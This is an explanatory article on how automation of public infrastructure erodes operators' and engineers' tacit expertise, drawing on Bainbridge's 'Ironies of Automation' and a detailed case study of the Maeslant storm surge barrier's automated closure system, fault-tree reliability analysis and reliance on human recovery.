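# Human oversight and the loss of tacit expertise in automated public infrastructure

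## Automated infrastructure, the people who watch it, and tacit knowledge

Public infrastructure is the physical equipment that a town or country runs for everyone, such as flood barriers, water treatment plants, power grids, air traffic control, metros and nuclear power stations. Operators once ran most of it by hand, opening valves, throwing switches and watching dials. Software now does much of that work, while people watch the software, stand by in case it fails, or repair the equipment. Human oversight means watching the system and stepping in when needed, and it depends on people who know how the system behaves. Much of what they know is unwritten, and automation can erode that knowledge in the people who are supposed to take over when it fails.

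### How a control system runs a plant

The basic unit of automatic control is the control loop. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes its parts. A sensor measures something physical, such as the level of water in a tank. A controller, usually a small industrial computer, compares the reading with a set point, the value the operators want. If the two differ, the controller sends a command to an actuator, a device such as a valve, breaker or motor that acts on the equipment. The sensor then measures the result, and the cycle repeats every few milliseconds in some loops and every few minutes in others. Engineers call this a closed loop because the output feeds back into the next command. In an open loop, the equipment follows established settings without that feedback. In manual mode, people do all the controlling.

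A plant contains many such loops. On a single site, a supervisory computer typically sends set points to the local controllers and collects their data. Networks that cover a whole region, such as water mains, railways or power lines, use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Controllers at the field sites run the local pumps or switches. A control centre polls these controllers regularly, say every 5 or 60 seconds, shows the readings on screens, and sends new set points as required. An operator who changes a number on one of these screens may move machinery many kilometres away.

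In manual work, a person reads the gauge, turns the valve, and sees what happens. Under supervisory control, software runs the process and a person monitors it and steps in when needed. In his short statement *Automation*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming the computer, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Of these tasks, perhaps only intervening still includes turning the valve.

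According to NIST's guide, some processes may need automatic controllers because they require faster or steadier responses than a human can reliably manage. But the guide also calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations, and it cites air traffic control as a system complex enough to need people who make sure that each control action serves the larger purpose. It advises owners to design systems that can step down from normal operation with full automation, to emergency operation with less automation and busier operators, and then to manual operation with none. The manual stage is useful only if someone on staff can still run the system by hand.

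### The jobs that remain, and what each requires

Four roles recur in automated systems. A manual operator runs the process directly. A human verifier checks an automated system's decisions and can correct or stop them. A standby team takes over or makes repairs when the automation fails, but does not check each decision. A maintainer inspects, tests and replaces equipment so that it fails less often. Job titles do not reliably show which role a person has. A control-room "operator" may start a shift as a verifier and become a manual operator when a controller breaks down.

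A verifier has to recognize a sound decision while the process is running and have enough time to object. A standby team doesn't need to judge individual decisions, but it has to arrive quickly and be able to work without the software.

People in these roles also have different kinds of expertise. Operating expertise is knowing how the plant behaves from hour to hour and how to respond. Maintenance expertise is knowing how the equipment wears and breaks, and how to repair it. Design expertise is knowing why the builders made the plant the way they did, and therefore what can safely be changed. Wells (2024), in *Hands-On Expertise Meets Theory*, found some tension between design and operating expertise in water utilities, and quotes a joke that the engineers "know everything, but nothing works", while the reverse is true of the operators. The engineers hold degrees that stress theory and design,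 earn significantly more and make the decisions. The operators work shifts, train hands-on and know the plant well.

An owner can lose one kind of expertise and keep the others. Automatic control mainly reduces operators' work. If anything, it adds to maintainers' work, since sensors, networks and software also need upkeep. Design expertise, by contrast, is vulnerable because hardly anyone gets to use it. In *Intergenerational transfer of engineering expertise*, Kamps, van den Boomen and colleagues (2024) studied the storm surge barriers of the Netherlands and found engineering tasks so infrequent that several careers pass between them.

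### Tacit knowledge

Much of this expertise is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by experience and cannot fully put into words. Polanyi starts *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Explicit knowledge is what people have written down or could write down, for example in drawings, procedures and code.

*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) explains more fully how this is possible. A cyclist can keep their balance without being able to say how, and even while holding a quite wrong theory of it. The paper's explanation is that people can be aware of something either by attending to it or by relying on it. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on the many small muscular movements that make it up. Attending to the movements spoils the performance, much as a batsman who looks at the bat instead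 of the ball will miss the stroke. Recognition works in the same way. People can pick out a familiar face at a glance, yet describe it in terms that would fit millions of others. Lists of symptoms from a textbook are useless to a medical student until the student has learned to apply them at the bedside. A plant operator who looks over a few trends and feels that something is off is probably more like a doctor than a cyclist.

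Polanyi treated tacitness as a matter of degree. People can make some of the particulars of a skill explicit by attending to them. Studies of workers' movements do this and help in training, though the learner still has to discover the knack of combining the movements. Kamps and colleagues accordingly describe a continuous scale from tacit to explicit. Management research also uses this scale. *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion* distinguishes the two kinds of knowledge along a continuum, and *The paradox of using tacit and explicit knowledge* finds that view especially valuable to an organisation working out its knowledge strategy. Polanyi's view implies that no knowledge is ever fully explicit, because a written instruction is useless to a reader who does not understand it, and he held that all understanding is tacit.

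*The retiring operator taking the plant with him*, a trade magazine article by Tempest, describes a veteran water plant operator who knows that a particular pump should never start until its neighbour has been running for ten minutes. She has not written this down, because to her it is just how the plant works. That knowledge is near the explicit end of the scale, since she could state it in a sentence if somebody asked the right question. But she also knows what a faint spike in conductivity at one monitoring station means about an industrial discharge kilometres upstream. She could write down some of that, but she would find it harder to explain how faint a spike is too faint to matter, or how a real spike differs from a sensor that has started to drift. The plant's SCADA logs will not fill the gap, because they record what the system did but not why an operator responded to it.

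Documents can convey the pump rule but convey the spike poorly. Polanyi's account suggests this is because any instruction leaves a gap that the pupil has to close by intelligent effort, and in closing it the pupil discovers what the teacher could not say. So the pupil has to try the task, preferably beside someone who can judge the attempt. Kamps and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, call mentoring the tool best suited to tacit knowledge and say it requires time spent on the real task, reflection, and feedback.

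The authentic task is the condition most easily lost. Kamps and colleagues cite Matthew Beane's research on surgeons who trained with surgical robots. Robot-assisted operations have no low-risk part, such as stitching, that a senior surgeon can hand to an apprentice, and the apprentices' learning suffered. In infrastructure, the task may not come up. *Leveraging Research for Knowledge Continuity* (Kamps, van den Boomen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Dutch public works agency has assigned apprentices to experts close to retirement, but that this has not always worked because there may be no relevant job for the two to do together before the expert leaves.

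Mentoring also has a weakness, because the knowledge stays in people and leaves when they do. Most utilities would be wise to use both mentors and manuals. Pennsylvania American Water combines job-shadowing, mentoring and written procedures. Even so, Dan Rickard, a senior operations leader there with four decades in the business, told Tempest that "we also lose some, which is just going to happen."

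### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist then at University College London, gave the classic account of how automation undermines the expertise it still needs. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. The five-page paper reports no experiment of its own and draws on other people's studies to make its argument.

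The designer thinks of the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The two most important are monitoring the automatic system and taking over from it (or calling someone more experienced) when it goes wrong.

Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill decays without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which operators had to move a process to a new level. Experienced operators made very few adjustments and the output moved there smoothly, but with inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. A formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already,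 so the process needs unusual actions and the operator ought to be more skilled than average.

Automation also weakens operators' ability to diagnose faults, because people easily recall what they use often and come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result. They mostly forget theory learned in a classroom without practice. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing, which training cannot teach in advance and which a person called in by an alarm has no time to absorb beforehand. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift began to get a feel for what the process was doing.

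Bainbridge was, if anything, more pessimistic about monitoring. Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore install alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system stops working. Having operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

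Asking a person to monitor the computer also raises a logical problem. The owner installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person and considers more variables. The person therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can at most judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should determine whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task" for this reason.

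As automation improves, operators intervene less often and so get less practice at it. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Some parts of this argument are stronger than others. Studies support the claims that unused skills decay and that vigilance is limited. The point about checking holds for decisions that a programmer can fully specify from data the computer has, but is weaker where the person can see or hear something the sensors miss. Bainbridge also allowed for easier cases. A plant with frequent alarms gives its operators plenty of practice. A process that is simple and cheap to stop can shut itself down. One that fails within seconds needs an automatic response because nobody could react in time. The trouble is worst in systems that seldom fail, cannot just stop, and leave people minutes to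 act, which describes much public infrastructure.

Bainbridge recommended that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, if that was not possible, practise on a simulator. Because a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, she wanted training to teach general strategies more than set responses. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, are more wary of this sort of answer. They take an irony in Bainbridge's sense to be a solution that makes the problem worse, and they apply the idea to their field's reliance on training and procedures as well as on automation. If they are right, we cannot assume that more training will help.

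Three common terms describe parts of the problem. Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine now does the work. The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of taking over from automation after only watching it. The two overlap, but even a fully skilled operator can lose track of what the process is doing after one quiet hour. Simulator practice helps with deskilling but does much less for an operator who has lost track, who needs good displays and a few minutes to catch up. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It mainly affects verifiers. Psychologists have measured it in experiments, and the European Union's AI Act mentions it by name.

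### Three ways to lose expertise

Expertise can disappear because experts retire, because skills fade in the people who stay, or because newcomers never acquire them. Managers tend to notice retirement because it happens on a known date. Tempest cites a 2025 survey by the American Water Works Association in which 21% of utility employees were eligible to retire within five years. *Bridging the Knowledge Gap*, a presentation about South Platte Renew, Colorado's third-largest wastewater plant, describes how several senior operators retired or moved on within a short period, taking much of the plant's "operational memory" with them. A largely inexperienced team then had to run complex treatment processes with minimal guidance.

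Automation increases how much knowledge an organization loses when veterans retire, because they may be the last employees who ever did the work by hand. *Over reliant and underprepared* (2026), an interview study of emergency services, found that as older first responders retire or leave operational posts, the services lose the knowledge of how to work without the technology.

Fading skill is harder to see because the staff and their certificates stay the same, and only a drill or a real takeover reveals the loss. It can also stay hidden for decades if the operators were very good to begin with. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants monitored by former manual operators were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

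Those later generations have since arrived. Tom Walski, a water engineer whom Tempest interviewed, has heard of control-room operators who know a pump station only as a symbol on the screen, with no idea where it is or how to run its pumps by hand. This is hearsay, and a count would be useful. But *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) uses an economic model to work out a plausible mechanism behind it.

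In Ide's model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up with that expert's skill. Experts take on novices because production includes routine tasks that machines cannot yet do. When machines take over more of these tasks, the best experts need fewer novices, the displaced novices go to weaker experts, and the next generation of experts is less skilled than it would have been. Output rises immediately, but growth can slow afterwards. This can happen even if the total number of entry-level jobs stays the same, because it depends on which experts the novices learn from. Displaced novices cannot pay the best experts to take them on, because they have no savings and a lender cannot repossess tacit knowledge. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable. Automation can also have the opposite effect.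 If it lets each top expert run a much larger operation, more novices may work for the best experts, and knowledge then spreads faster.

Ide models a whole economy, and a waterworks may behave differently. The basic version of the model also assumes that novices learn everything an expert knows just by working beside them, which is optimistic given what happened to Beane's apprentice surgeons. Newcomers who lose hands-on practice as well as good mentors would presumably do worse than the model's novices.

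Each kind of loss needs its own remedy. Having experts work alongside their successors before retiring helps preserve their knowledge, provided there is real work to share. Regular practice helps the people who stay keep their skills. Newcomers need tasks to learn on, and in a highly automated plant someone may have to set those tasks aside for them, even though this makes the plant somewhat less efficient.

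How exposed a particular barrier, plant or control room is depends on the answers to four questions. In normal operation, does the software decide alone, or can a person refuse its decisions? Who can take over when the software fails, and how soon can they be there? How do these people practise if the real event comes once in several years? Whom does the owner hire now, and do the new recruits still get work that could teach them what the veterans know?

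## The Maeslant storm surge barrier: a computer closes it and a human team stands by

The Maeslant barrier consists of two floating gates, each 210 metres long and 22 metres high, in the Nieuwe Waterweg, the canal that connects the port of Rotterdam with the North Sea. The gates normally rest in docks on either bank so that ships can pass. When a storm surge threatens, software decides whether and when to close them and runs the closure without human approval. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch public works agency that manages the barrier, states on its web page *Maeslant Barrier* that human intervention is in principle unnecessary, but that a team is always on hand during a flood threat to monitor the process and step in. On the available figures, however, the barrier stays within its legal failure limit only if people rescue most of the closures that would otherwise fail.

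### From a water-level forecast to a moving gate

A computer system called the BOS (Beslis en Ondersteunend Systeem, or decision and support system) decides when to close the barrier. According to CGI, the company that built and manages it, the BOS uses readings from weather stations and buoys to forecast water levels near Rotterdam and Dordrecht every ten minutes. It triggers a closure if the forecast rises above 3.00 metres at Rotterdam or 2.90 metres at Dordrecht. Both heights are measured from NAP, the Dutch reference level, roughly mean sea level. The BOS also controls the smaller Hartel barrier nearby.

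The timing of a closure depends on the Rhine's flow, because a closed barrier holds back the river as well as the sea. Waasdorp's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact* (2025), describes two procedures. When the river flow is normal, the barrier closes once the sea reaches 2 metres above NAP. When the flow exceeds 6,000 cubic metres per second, the barrier closes at slack water, the short pause when the tide turns, which leaves room behind it for the river water.

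The BOS sends commands only for the main phases of a closure, and two further layers of software carry them out. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes both. BesW runs the pumps, valves and dock doors, and BesL runs the locomobile, the motor unit that pushes a gate out of its dock. Each gate has its own BesW and BesL. To close the barrier, BesW floods the docks and opens their doors, BesL drives the gates into the river, and BesW then lets water into the gates until they sink onto a sill on the riverbed. The BOS sends each new command only after the control system has reported back on the previous action, a technician explained in *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007), a report on the barrier's first storm closure in the Dutch water magazine H2O.

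People can intervene in this chain at two points. Operators can send commands to BesW through a manual interface instead of relying on the BOS. They can also control individual devices locally, provided BesW allows it. This is close to the step-down from automatic to manual operation that NIST recommends, and each step requires the staff to know more. Someone who takes over from the BOS has to know when to close and in what order. Someone working at a single pump also has to know how that pump affects the balance of a floating wall 210 metres long.

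### Why a computer makes the decision

CGI gives two reasons for letting a computer decide when to close the barrier. A closure stops shipping and costs millions of euros, so the barrier should close only when necessary and for as short a time as possible. The barrier also had to meet a target of no more than one flood in 10,000 years, which CGI translates into at most one wrong decision in 100,000 to leave it open in a storm. CGI says people fail once in every 1,000 decisions, so the responsible ministry thought a computer would be safer.

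CGI has an obvious interest in this argument, and the figure for people is crude because no single error rate covers every human decision. In the error tables that Waasdorp uses, from a handbook well known in the nuclear industry, the chance of a mistake ranges from 0.001 for a highly trained operator detecting something simple to 0.6 for an untrained operator diagnosing a complex fault. CGI estimates that demonstrating the computer's error rate by testing would take at least 2,000 years, so the developers relied on strict design methods, code inspections and two fault-tolerant computers.

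Rijkswaterstaat had made the opposite choice a decade earlier at the Eastern Scheldt barrier. There, a team of people decides whether to close the barrier, and a computer helps and checks them, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Het beslissysteem van de stormvloedkering Oosterschelde* (1986). A separate automatic system closes the barrier if the water gets too high and the team has not acted.

Rijkswaterstaat's *Vraagspecificatie Eisen Beslis- en Besturingssysteem Stormvloedkering Ramspol* (2019), a specification for a new control system at a third Dutch barrier, Ramspol, says that the original designers assumed that people were the biggest source of failure and that automation was infallible. But water and weather conditions regularly called for a different action from the one the software took, sometimes because of information the software didn't have. Programmers could have covered these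 cases, though the extra complexity would have made the system less available and possibly less reliable. The agency came to see people as indispensable, and it asked for a new system that shows operators the reasons for its actions and lets them intervene at any time. Ramspol has inflatable bellows instead of floating gates, so its problems don't prove that Maeslant's BOS has the same ones, but they are evidence against the general assumption that removing people makes a barrier safer.

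### The team on site since 1997

The barrier went into service in 1997 and first closed for a storm on 8 November 2007. The computer ran the closure, while three teams, nearly 20 people in all, stayed at the barrier throughout. H2O describes one team for hydraulics, one of technical specialists and one for decisions. Two of the specialists had been involved since the construction and had learned the trade on site. They followed the closure on monitors and could switch to manual control.

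H2O gives no headcount for 1997, so it is hard to tell whether the team has grown or shrunk. In the 2019 slides *Maeslant Barrier History, Present & Future*, Walraven, a Rijkswaterstaat employee, treats trained staff as a contribution to the barrier's reliability, to be maintained through exercises, procedures, tests and exams. Walraven also warns that the necessary knowledge is scarce and that people can often gain it only by taking an active part in operational work.

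Some of the people with this expertise work outside the agency. Computable's *Logica beheert ict Europoortkering tot 2028* (2011) reports that Rijkswaterstaat awarded the existing supplier the contract to maintain the BOS until 2028 without a tender, because no other company could provide the complex knowledge at short notice. The standby team can take over from the BOS during a storm, but this does not mean the team can repair or change the system.

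### The closure of 21 December 2023

*Stormvloed tijdens storm Pia van 21 en 22 december 2023* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024), the official account of the storm, describes the Maeslant barrier's closure as its first automatic one "at the normal closure level". The qualification is needed because the computer had also run the closure in 2007. Don de Bake, who led the operation at the barrier during Pia, adds in a contribution to the report that the water had never exceeded the formal closure level before, so the 2007 closure must have used a lower one.

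At about 01:00 on 21 December the BOS paged the operational team. By about 03:00 the team was complete on both banks and at the Hartel barrier, and the expected closing time was 20:10. The port received a first warning at 12:10 and a request to stop shipping at 16:30, and the signals at the barrier turned red at 18:30. The gates floated out at 20:10, as planned some 17 hours earlier. They began to sink half an hour later, and both were on the riverbed around 21:30. The sea at Hook of Holland peaked at 3.13 metres above NAP at 22:20, while the water at Rotterdam, behind the barrier, reached at most 2.44 metres.

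By about 02:00 the river level had risen above the falling sea level, so the gates could come up again. They were back in their docks around 04:30, and ships were moving by 05:00. The team disbanded, "tired but satisfied", shortly before 06:00, about 27 hours after it had assembled.

De Bake describes the team's task as supervising the closure and intervening if the BOS broke down or seemed about to make a wrong decision. The team therefore had two of the roles described in the previous section, human verifier and standby team. It had no reason to act as either during this closure, and De Bake mentions no disagreement with the BOS and no alternative plan. The forecasts had been fairly constant in the hours before the closure, and the national water management centre had already told the barrier managers that a closure was likely.

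But the decision was close. The BOS closes the barrier when the forecast for Rotterdam is above 3.00 metres, and the water management centre's own forecast, issued at 10:00 that morning, was exactly 3.00 metres. A verifier with only that number could have argued for closing the barrier or for leaving it open. *Storm surge barrier performance* (Mooyaart, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) assumes a typical forecast error of 0.2 metres. In its model, a surge that peaks exactly at the closure level has a 50% chance of triggering a closure, and one that peaks 0.4 metres higher has a chance of about 98%. Wrong decisions are therefore most likely in marginal storms, when a human checker also has the least information to decide with. These storms are not the most dangerous, because Rotterdam's inner defences can withstand about 3.6 metres.

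Staff at the Eastern Scheldt barrier had more to think about that night. The low tide after the surge was unusually high, and for a long time they did not know whether they could open the barrier at low water or would have to keep it shut until after the next high tide. The sea eventually dropped just far enough for them to open it.

The Maeslant team was in place 17 hours before the gates moved, an important advantage over most people who stand by for a machine. The operators Bainbridge described gave themselves half an hour at most. Calling people early also gets them there before the roads become difficult. One of Walraven's slides describes the access road during a closure as jammed with traffic and "almost inundated (by water and spectators)". A long wait helps with the out-of-the-loop problem, but it doesn't give people a skill they never had, and 27 hours is a very long watch unless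 colleagues take turns.

### How the fault tree works

One successful closure is weak evidence that the barrier is reliable enough. By law, the Maeslant barrier may fail at most once in 100 closure requests, according to Adviescollege ICT-toetsing's *Definitief BIT-advies project BEST2DO* (2023), a review of plans to replace some of the control software. A barrier that failed ten times as often would still close nine times out of ten. Storms are too rare to show the actual failure rate. Mooyaart and colleagues' simplest model gives about six closures per century at the 3.00-metre level. Rijkswaterstaat tests the equipment every month and closes the barrier once a year for practice, but it mostly has to calculate the barrier's reliability.

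It does so with a fault tree, a diagram used to compute the chance of a system failure from the chances of component failures. The top of the tree is the event to avoid, such as "the barrier does not close". Below it are its possible causes, then their causes, down to basic events such as a broken winch. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the event above, the analyst adds their chances, which is accurate as long as the chances are small. If several failures have to coincide, the analyst multiplies their chances, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

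According to Walraven, the Maeslant tree had about 9,000 basic events in 2019. About 5,000 concerned components, and 4,000 were modelling events, such as the fraction of time in which a fault would lead to failure. The tree filled roughly 1,600 A4 pages, and staff updated it twice a year.

One of those components is a pump. Each gate has 30 pumps to control how deep it floats. A pump can refuse to start, with a chance of 8.6×10⁻⁶ each time, or it can start and then break down, with a chance of 3.0×10⁻⁶ for every hour it runs. For a closure in which it has to run for 8 hours:

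8.6×10⁻⁶ + (8 × 3.0×10⁻⁶) = 3.26×10⁻⁵

The chance that a given pump fails is 3.26×10⁻⁵ per closure, or about 1 in 31,000. With 60 pumps on the two gates, the chance that at least one fails is about 60 times as high, or 1 in 500. One failure need not stop the closure, because the system is supposed to keep working when a few pumps fail. The chance that two particular pumps both fail is 3.26×10⁻⁵ squared, or about one in a billion.

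That last number depends on the assumption that the pumps fail independently. Walraven describes a case of human error in which all the bolts had been tightened too hard. A mistake like this can weaken many parts at once, and multiplying their separate probabilities of failure then gives a figure that is far too low. An expert at Rijkswaterstaat told Waasdorp about another case, in which nobody tested a water pump after maintenance and the fault was discovered only when the barrier needed the pump.

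Waasdorp found that, in the current fault tree, the most likely cause of failure is the software that opens the dock doors, not the pumps. The estimate for that software comes from an old method that later researchers have criticized as unreliable, so the software may be less likely to fail than estimated. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing looked at about 2,100 incidents at the Maeslant and Hartel barriers over twelve years and could not trace any to errors in the control software it was reviewing. However, that review covered BesL and the Hartel barrier's system, and the dock doors belong to BesW. Beers and colleagues translated the BesW design into a mathematical model and found at least one flaw: if pumps malfunction, the design can switch on more pumps than the electricity supply allows.

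Waasdorp reports that a single person currently maintains the tree. Rijkswaterstaat concluded in its 2022 statutory assessment, which the thesis quotes, that outsiders cannot independently verify the analysis because its assumptions, input data and modelling approach are not transparent enough. If only one person can find their way around the tree, a good part of what makes it usable is probably tacit, even though the document runs to 1,600 pages.

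### Adding the people afterwards

The fault tree on its own gives a non-closure probability (the chance that the barrier fails to close when required) of 0.07, seven times the legal limit. The thesis prints this figure as 0.7 in one place, but 0.07 is correct, because elsewhere Waasdorp adds an event with a probability of 0.05 to the tree and gets 0.12, which is possible only if the original figure was 0.07 (1 − 0.93 × 0.95 ≈ 0.12).

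Rijkswaterstaat closes the gap with OPSCHEP, a model that calculates the chance that people will fail to fix a fault. Analysts first identify the fault tree's minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that would keep the barrier open. Then, wherever staff have a suitable procedure for rescuing the closure, they multiply the chance of the combination by the human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at that task under those conditions. To use invented numbers, if a combination occurs once in 1,000 closures and staff fail to carry out the remedy one time in ten, the combination counts for only 1 in 10,000.

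Because human actions are added only afterwards, the tree is a poor guide to what most needs fixing. The dock-door software tops the list of technical failures, but it may hardly matter if staff can easily open a door by hand. A less likely fault that staff can't fix by hand could be more dangerous. Waasdorp therefore recommends including human actions in the tree.

The thesis does not work out how much the official result depends on the staff, but a simplified calculation gives a rough estimate. If the technical tree gives 0.07 and the total has to be 0.01, then only 0.01 / 0.07, or about 14%, of the technical failures may remain. The staff would have to recover the other 86%, or six failures in seven. This assumes that human recovery accounts for the whole difference and that the barrier only just meets its limit.

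The average also obscures the harder cases. If a tenth of the technical failures have no manual remedy, people have to rescue about 95% of the rest. If more than a seventh have none, even perfect staff could not keep the barrier within the limit. But raising the estimated reliability of the dock-door software by one class would lower the technical figure by a fifth, to 0.056, and the share that people have to rescue to 82%.

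In Mooyaart and colleagues' simple model, the sea rises above 3.6 metres, the most that Rotterdam's inner defences can take, about once in 100 years. If the barrier fails once in 100 closures, the city floods once in 10,000 years, which was the original target. If it failed seven times in 100, with no rescue, the city would flood about once in 1,400 years. Collapse of the barrier contributes only about one flood in a million years.

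The designers took people out of the closure decision because an error rate of 1 in 1,000 seemed too high. Yet the calculation includes people to deal with stuck doors and failed pumps, where a failure rate of about 1 in 7 is acceptable. That is a much easier standard per attempt, but the faults are more varied, and staff may have to deal with them at night in a storm. A closure takes two and a half hours on average, whereas the maintenance plan allows up to 48 hours to repair a pump, so staff will often have to work around a fault to complete a closure during a storm.

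### What the staff's training is worth

The error probabilities in OPSCHEP come from THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), the handbook mentioned earlier. Nobody has checked them systematically against how the barrier's own staff perform. Waasdorp set out to explore this gap, among others. Using standard hazard-identification methods, Waasdorp alone compiled a list of 58 events that the official analysis may have missed or underestimated. The thesis narrows this list to three: unknown or underestimated events, ageing components and the untested reliability of human intervention. The long list also included loss of knowledge between generations. Experts thought its impact could be significant, but Waasdorp included it in the first of the three and did not estimate it separately.

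Waasdorp used the THERP tables to estimate error probabilities for human intervention during a closure. He matched typical tasks, from noticing a signal to carrying out a complex procedure under time pressure, to entries in the tables and took error probabilities for three levels of training. A computer simulation then drew 10,000 samples for each level. Waasdorp scaled the results so that the value for nominally trained staff equalled the legal limit.

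| Training of staff | Estimated non-closure probability |
| --- | --- |
| High | 0.004 |
| Nominal | 0.01 (assumed) |
| Low | 0.09 |

The middle figure is therefore an input, and only the ratios are results. Better training cuts the risk by a factor of 2.5, while poor training multiplies it by nine. If these ratios are roughly right, Rijkswaterstaat would raise the risk much more by letting skills slip than it would lower it by improving them further.

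The bottom figure of 0.09 is doubtful because it is higher than the 0.07 that the technical tree gives with no human help, which would make badly trained staff worse than none. This is possible, since people can also cause failures, but the method doesn't include such failures. It only multiplies the chance of a machine failure by the chance that people then fail to deal with it. The error probably comes from the scaling, which treats the barrier's entire failure probability as if it rose and fell with human error.

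Waasdorp asked nine experts about events that the official analysis misses or underrates, and four took part, in two rounds. They proposed such events and estimated the percentage by which each would raise the failure probability. The average of their middle estimates was 5% per event, which would take the probability from 0.01 to only 0.0105. But the experts disagreed widely. One thought the chance of failure might double in a storm as severe as the one the barrier was designed for, and the barrier has never closed in such a storm.

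Another of the four experts thought human decisions can make the barrier safer, and expressed this with negative percentages. Waasdorp calls the resulting negative values physically meaningless, which seems too harsh, because a change in a probability can be negative even though a probability can't. The official calculation also includes this benefit whenever it allows for staff rescuing a closure. The other experts were thinking more of the mistakes people make. Both effects are surely real, but nobody has measured their relative size.

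The thesis also combines all the experts' events, which gives a non-closure probability between 0.307 and 0.335, about thirty times the legal limit. This does not show that the barrier is unsafe, because almost all of the probability comes from the formula, which counts the original 1% again for every event. The published figures imply about 36 events, and with that many the formula would give 0.30 even if the experts had said that none of them mattered. Waasdorp warns repeatedly that the combined results are illustrative and "not decision-grade estimates".

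The barrier's legal compliance depends on a human success rate taken from a general handbook. Waasdorp suggests following the nuclear industry and the armed forces, which drill staff in realistic scenarios, assess their performance and record the results. Rijkswaterstaat could do this during the monthly tests and the yearly practice closure. If it gave the team unannounced faults to solve on some of these days and recorded how often they succeeded and how long they took, it could begin to replace the handbook's numbers with its own.

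## Dutch storm surge barriers: design knowledge lost as engineers retired

The monthly tests and yearly closure give the Maeslant barrier's operators regular practice, but its design engineers get very little because a major redesign happens only once every few decades. Kamps and colleagues studied how this affects engineering knowledge at Rijkswaterstaat's six storm surge barriers, and found that the agency has been unable to replace its retired expert engineers with equally skilled people. No closure has failed since the first of the barriers opened in 1958. The lost knowledge causes problems when engineers have to redesign parts that have worn out or are no longer sold, and Maeslant's control software has been especially difficult.

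### What the retired engineers knew

The researchers interviewed ten current and former professionals, including all the available engineers they could find from the design and construction phases. They then held 16 follow-up meetings over six months, visited three barriers, and read policy documents on knowledge and outsourcing going back to 1983. The central finding, that today's engineering advisers know less than the retired experts, rests on participants' judgement because nobody tested the engineers' knowledge. Some participants were retired experts assessing their own successors, but the participants were unanimous, including current staff.

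The knowledge the advisers lack includes the reasoning behind the design. When engineers re-examined the Maeslant design many years after construction, they found that the calculations were well documented but some of the underlying assumptions were unclear. The designers had made important decisions using tacit knowledge, which took great effort to reconstruct. Nobody had expected that later engineers would need these assumptions to re-evaluate the barrier for sea-level rise.

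The retired experts also understood how the parts affect one another, which one of them called "deep systems knowledge". For example, the order and speed at which the control software runs the pumps, valves and motors affect the forces on the structure, and the designers took the strength of the structure and its foundations into account when they designed the operating system. A programmer who makes a pump start earlier may therefore change a load on the foundations without seeing any sign of this in the code.

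Writing more down would help only up to a point. The Maeslant archive is already so large that staff have trouble finding things in it, and the few remaining design engineers guide them through it.

### Decades between one redesign and the next

Kamps and colleagues trace the problem partly to the barriers themselves. Each is more or less one of a kind, and a Rijkswaterstaat strategy paper they quote describes the barriers as "built as their own prototype". Most of the components are ordinary, and an engineer can learn about hydraulics or steel elsewhere, but not how a particular barrier behaves as a whole. Because the barriers are rarely used, their components wear differently from the same components in a factory, and there are few breakdowns to learn from. Engineers also can't experiment freely, because a failed experiment could leave a barrier unable to close.

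Engineers eventually need the design knowledge when parts become obsolete, either because nobody sells them any more or because they no longer meet current rules. The hardware and operating systems that ran the original Maeslant control software went off the market. At the Eastern Scheldt barrier, the outer staircases no longer met safety rules. The hydraulic oil no longer met environmental rules, so the hydraulics had to be changed too.

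According to the study, control systems last 10 to 15 years and mechanical and hydraulic systems last 25 to 35 years, while the average engineer stays at a barrier for about seven. The table shows how this affects continuity. Its last column is a rough calculation that assumes an engineer is equally likely to leave in any year.

| System | Time between replacements | Average stays in that time | Chance that an engineer from one replacement is still there for the next |
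| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control software and hardware | 10–15 years | 1.4–2.1 | 12–24% |
| Mechanical and hydraulic systems | 25–35 years | 3.6–5 | 1–3% |

A team of several engineers has a fair chance of keeping someone who has done the job before on a control system, but almost no chance of doing so for a mechanical system. Knowledge of the mechanical work would have to pass through three or four people who never used it.

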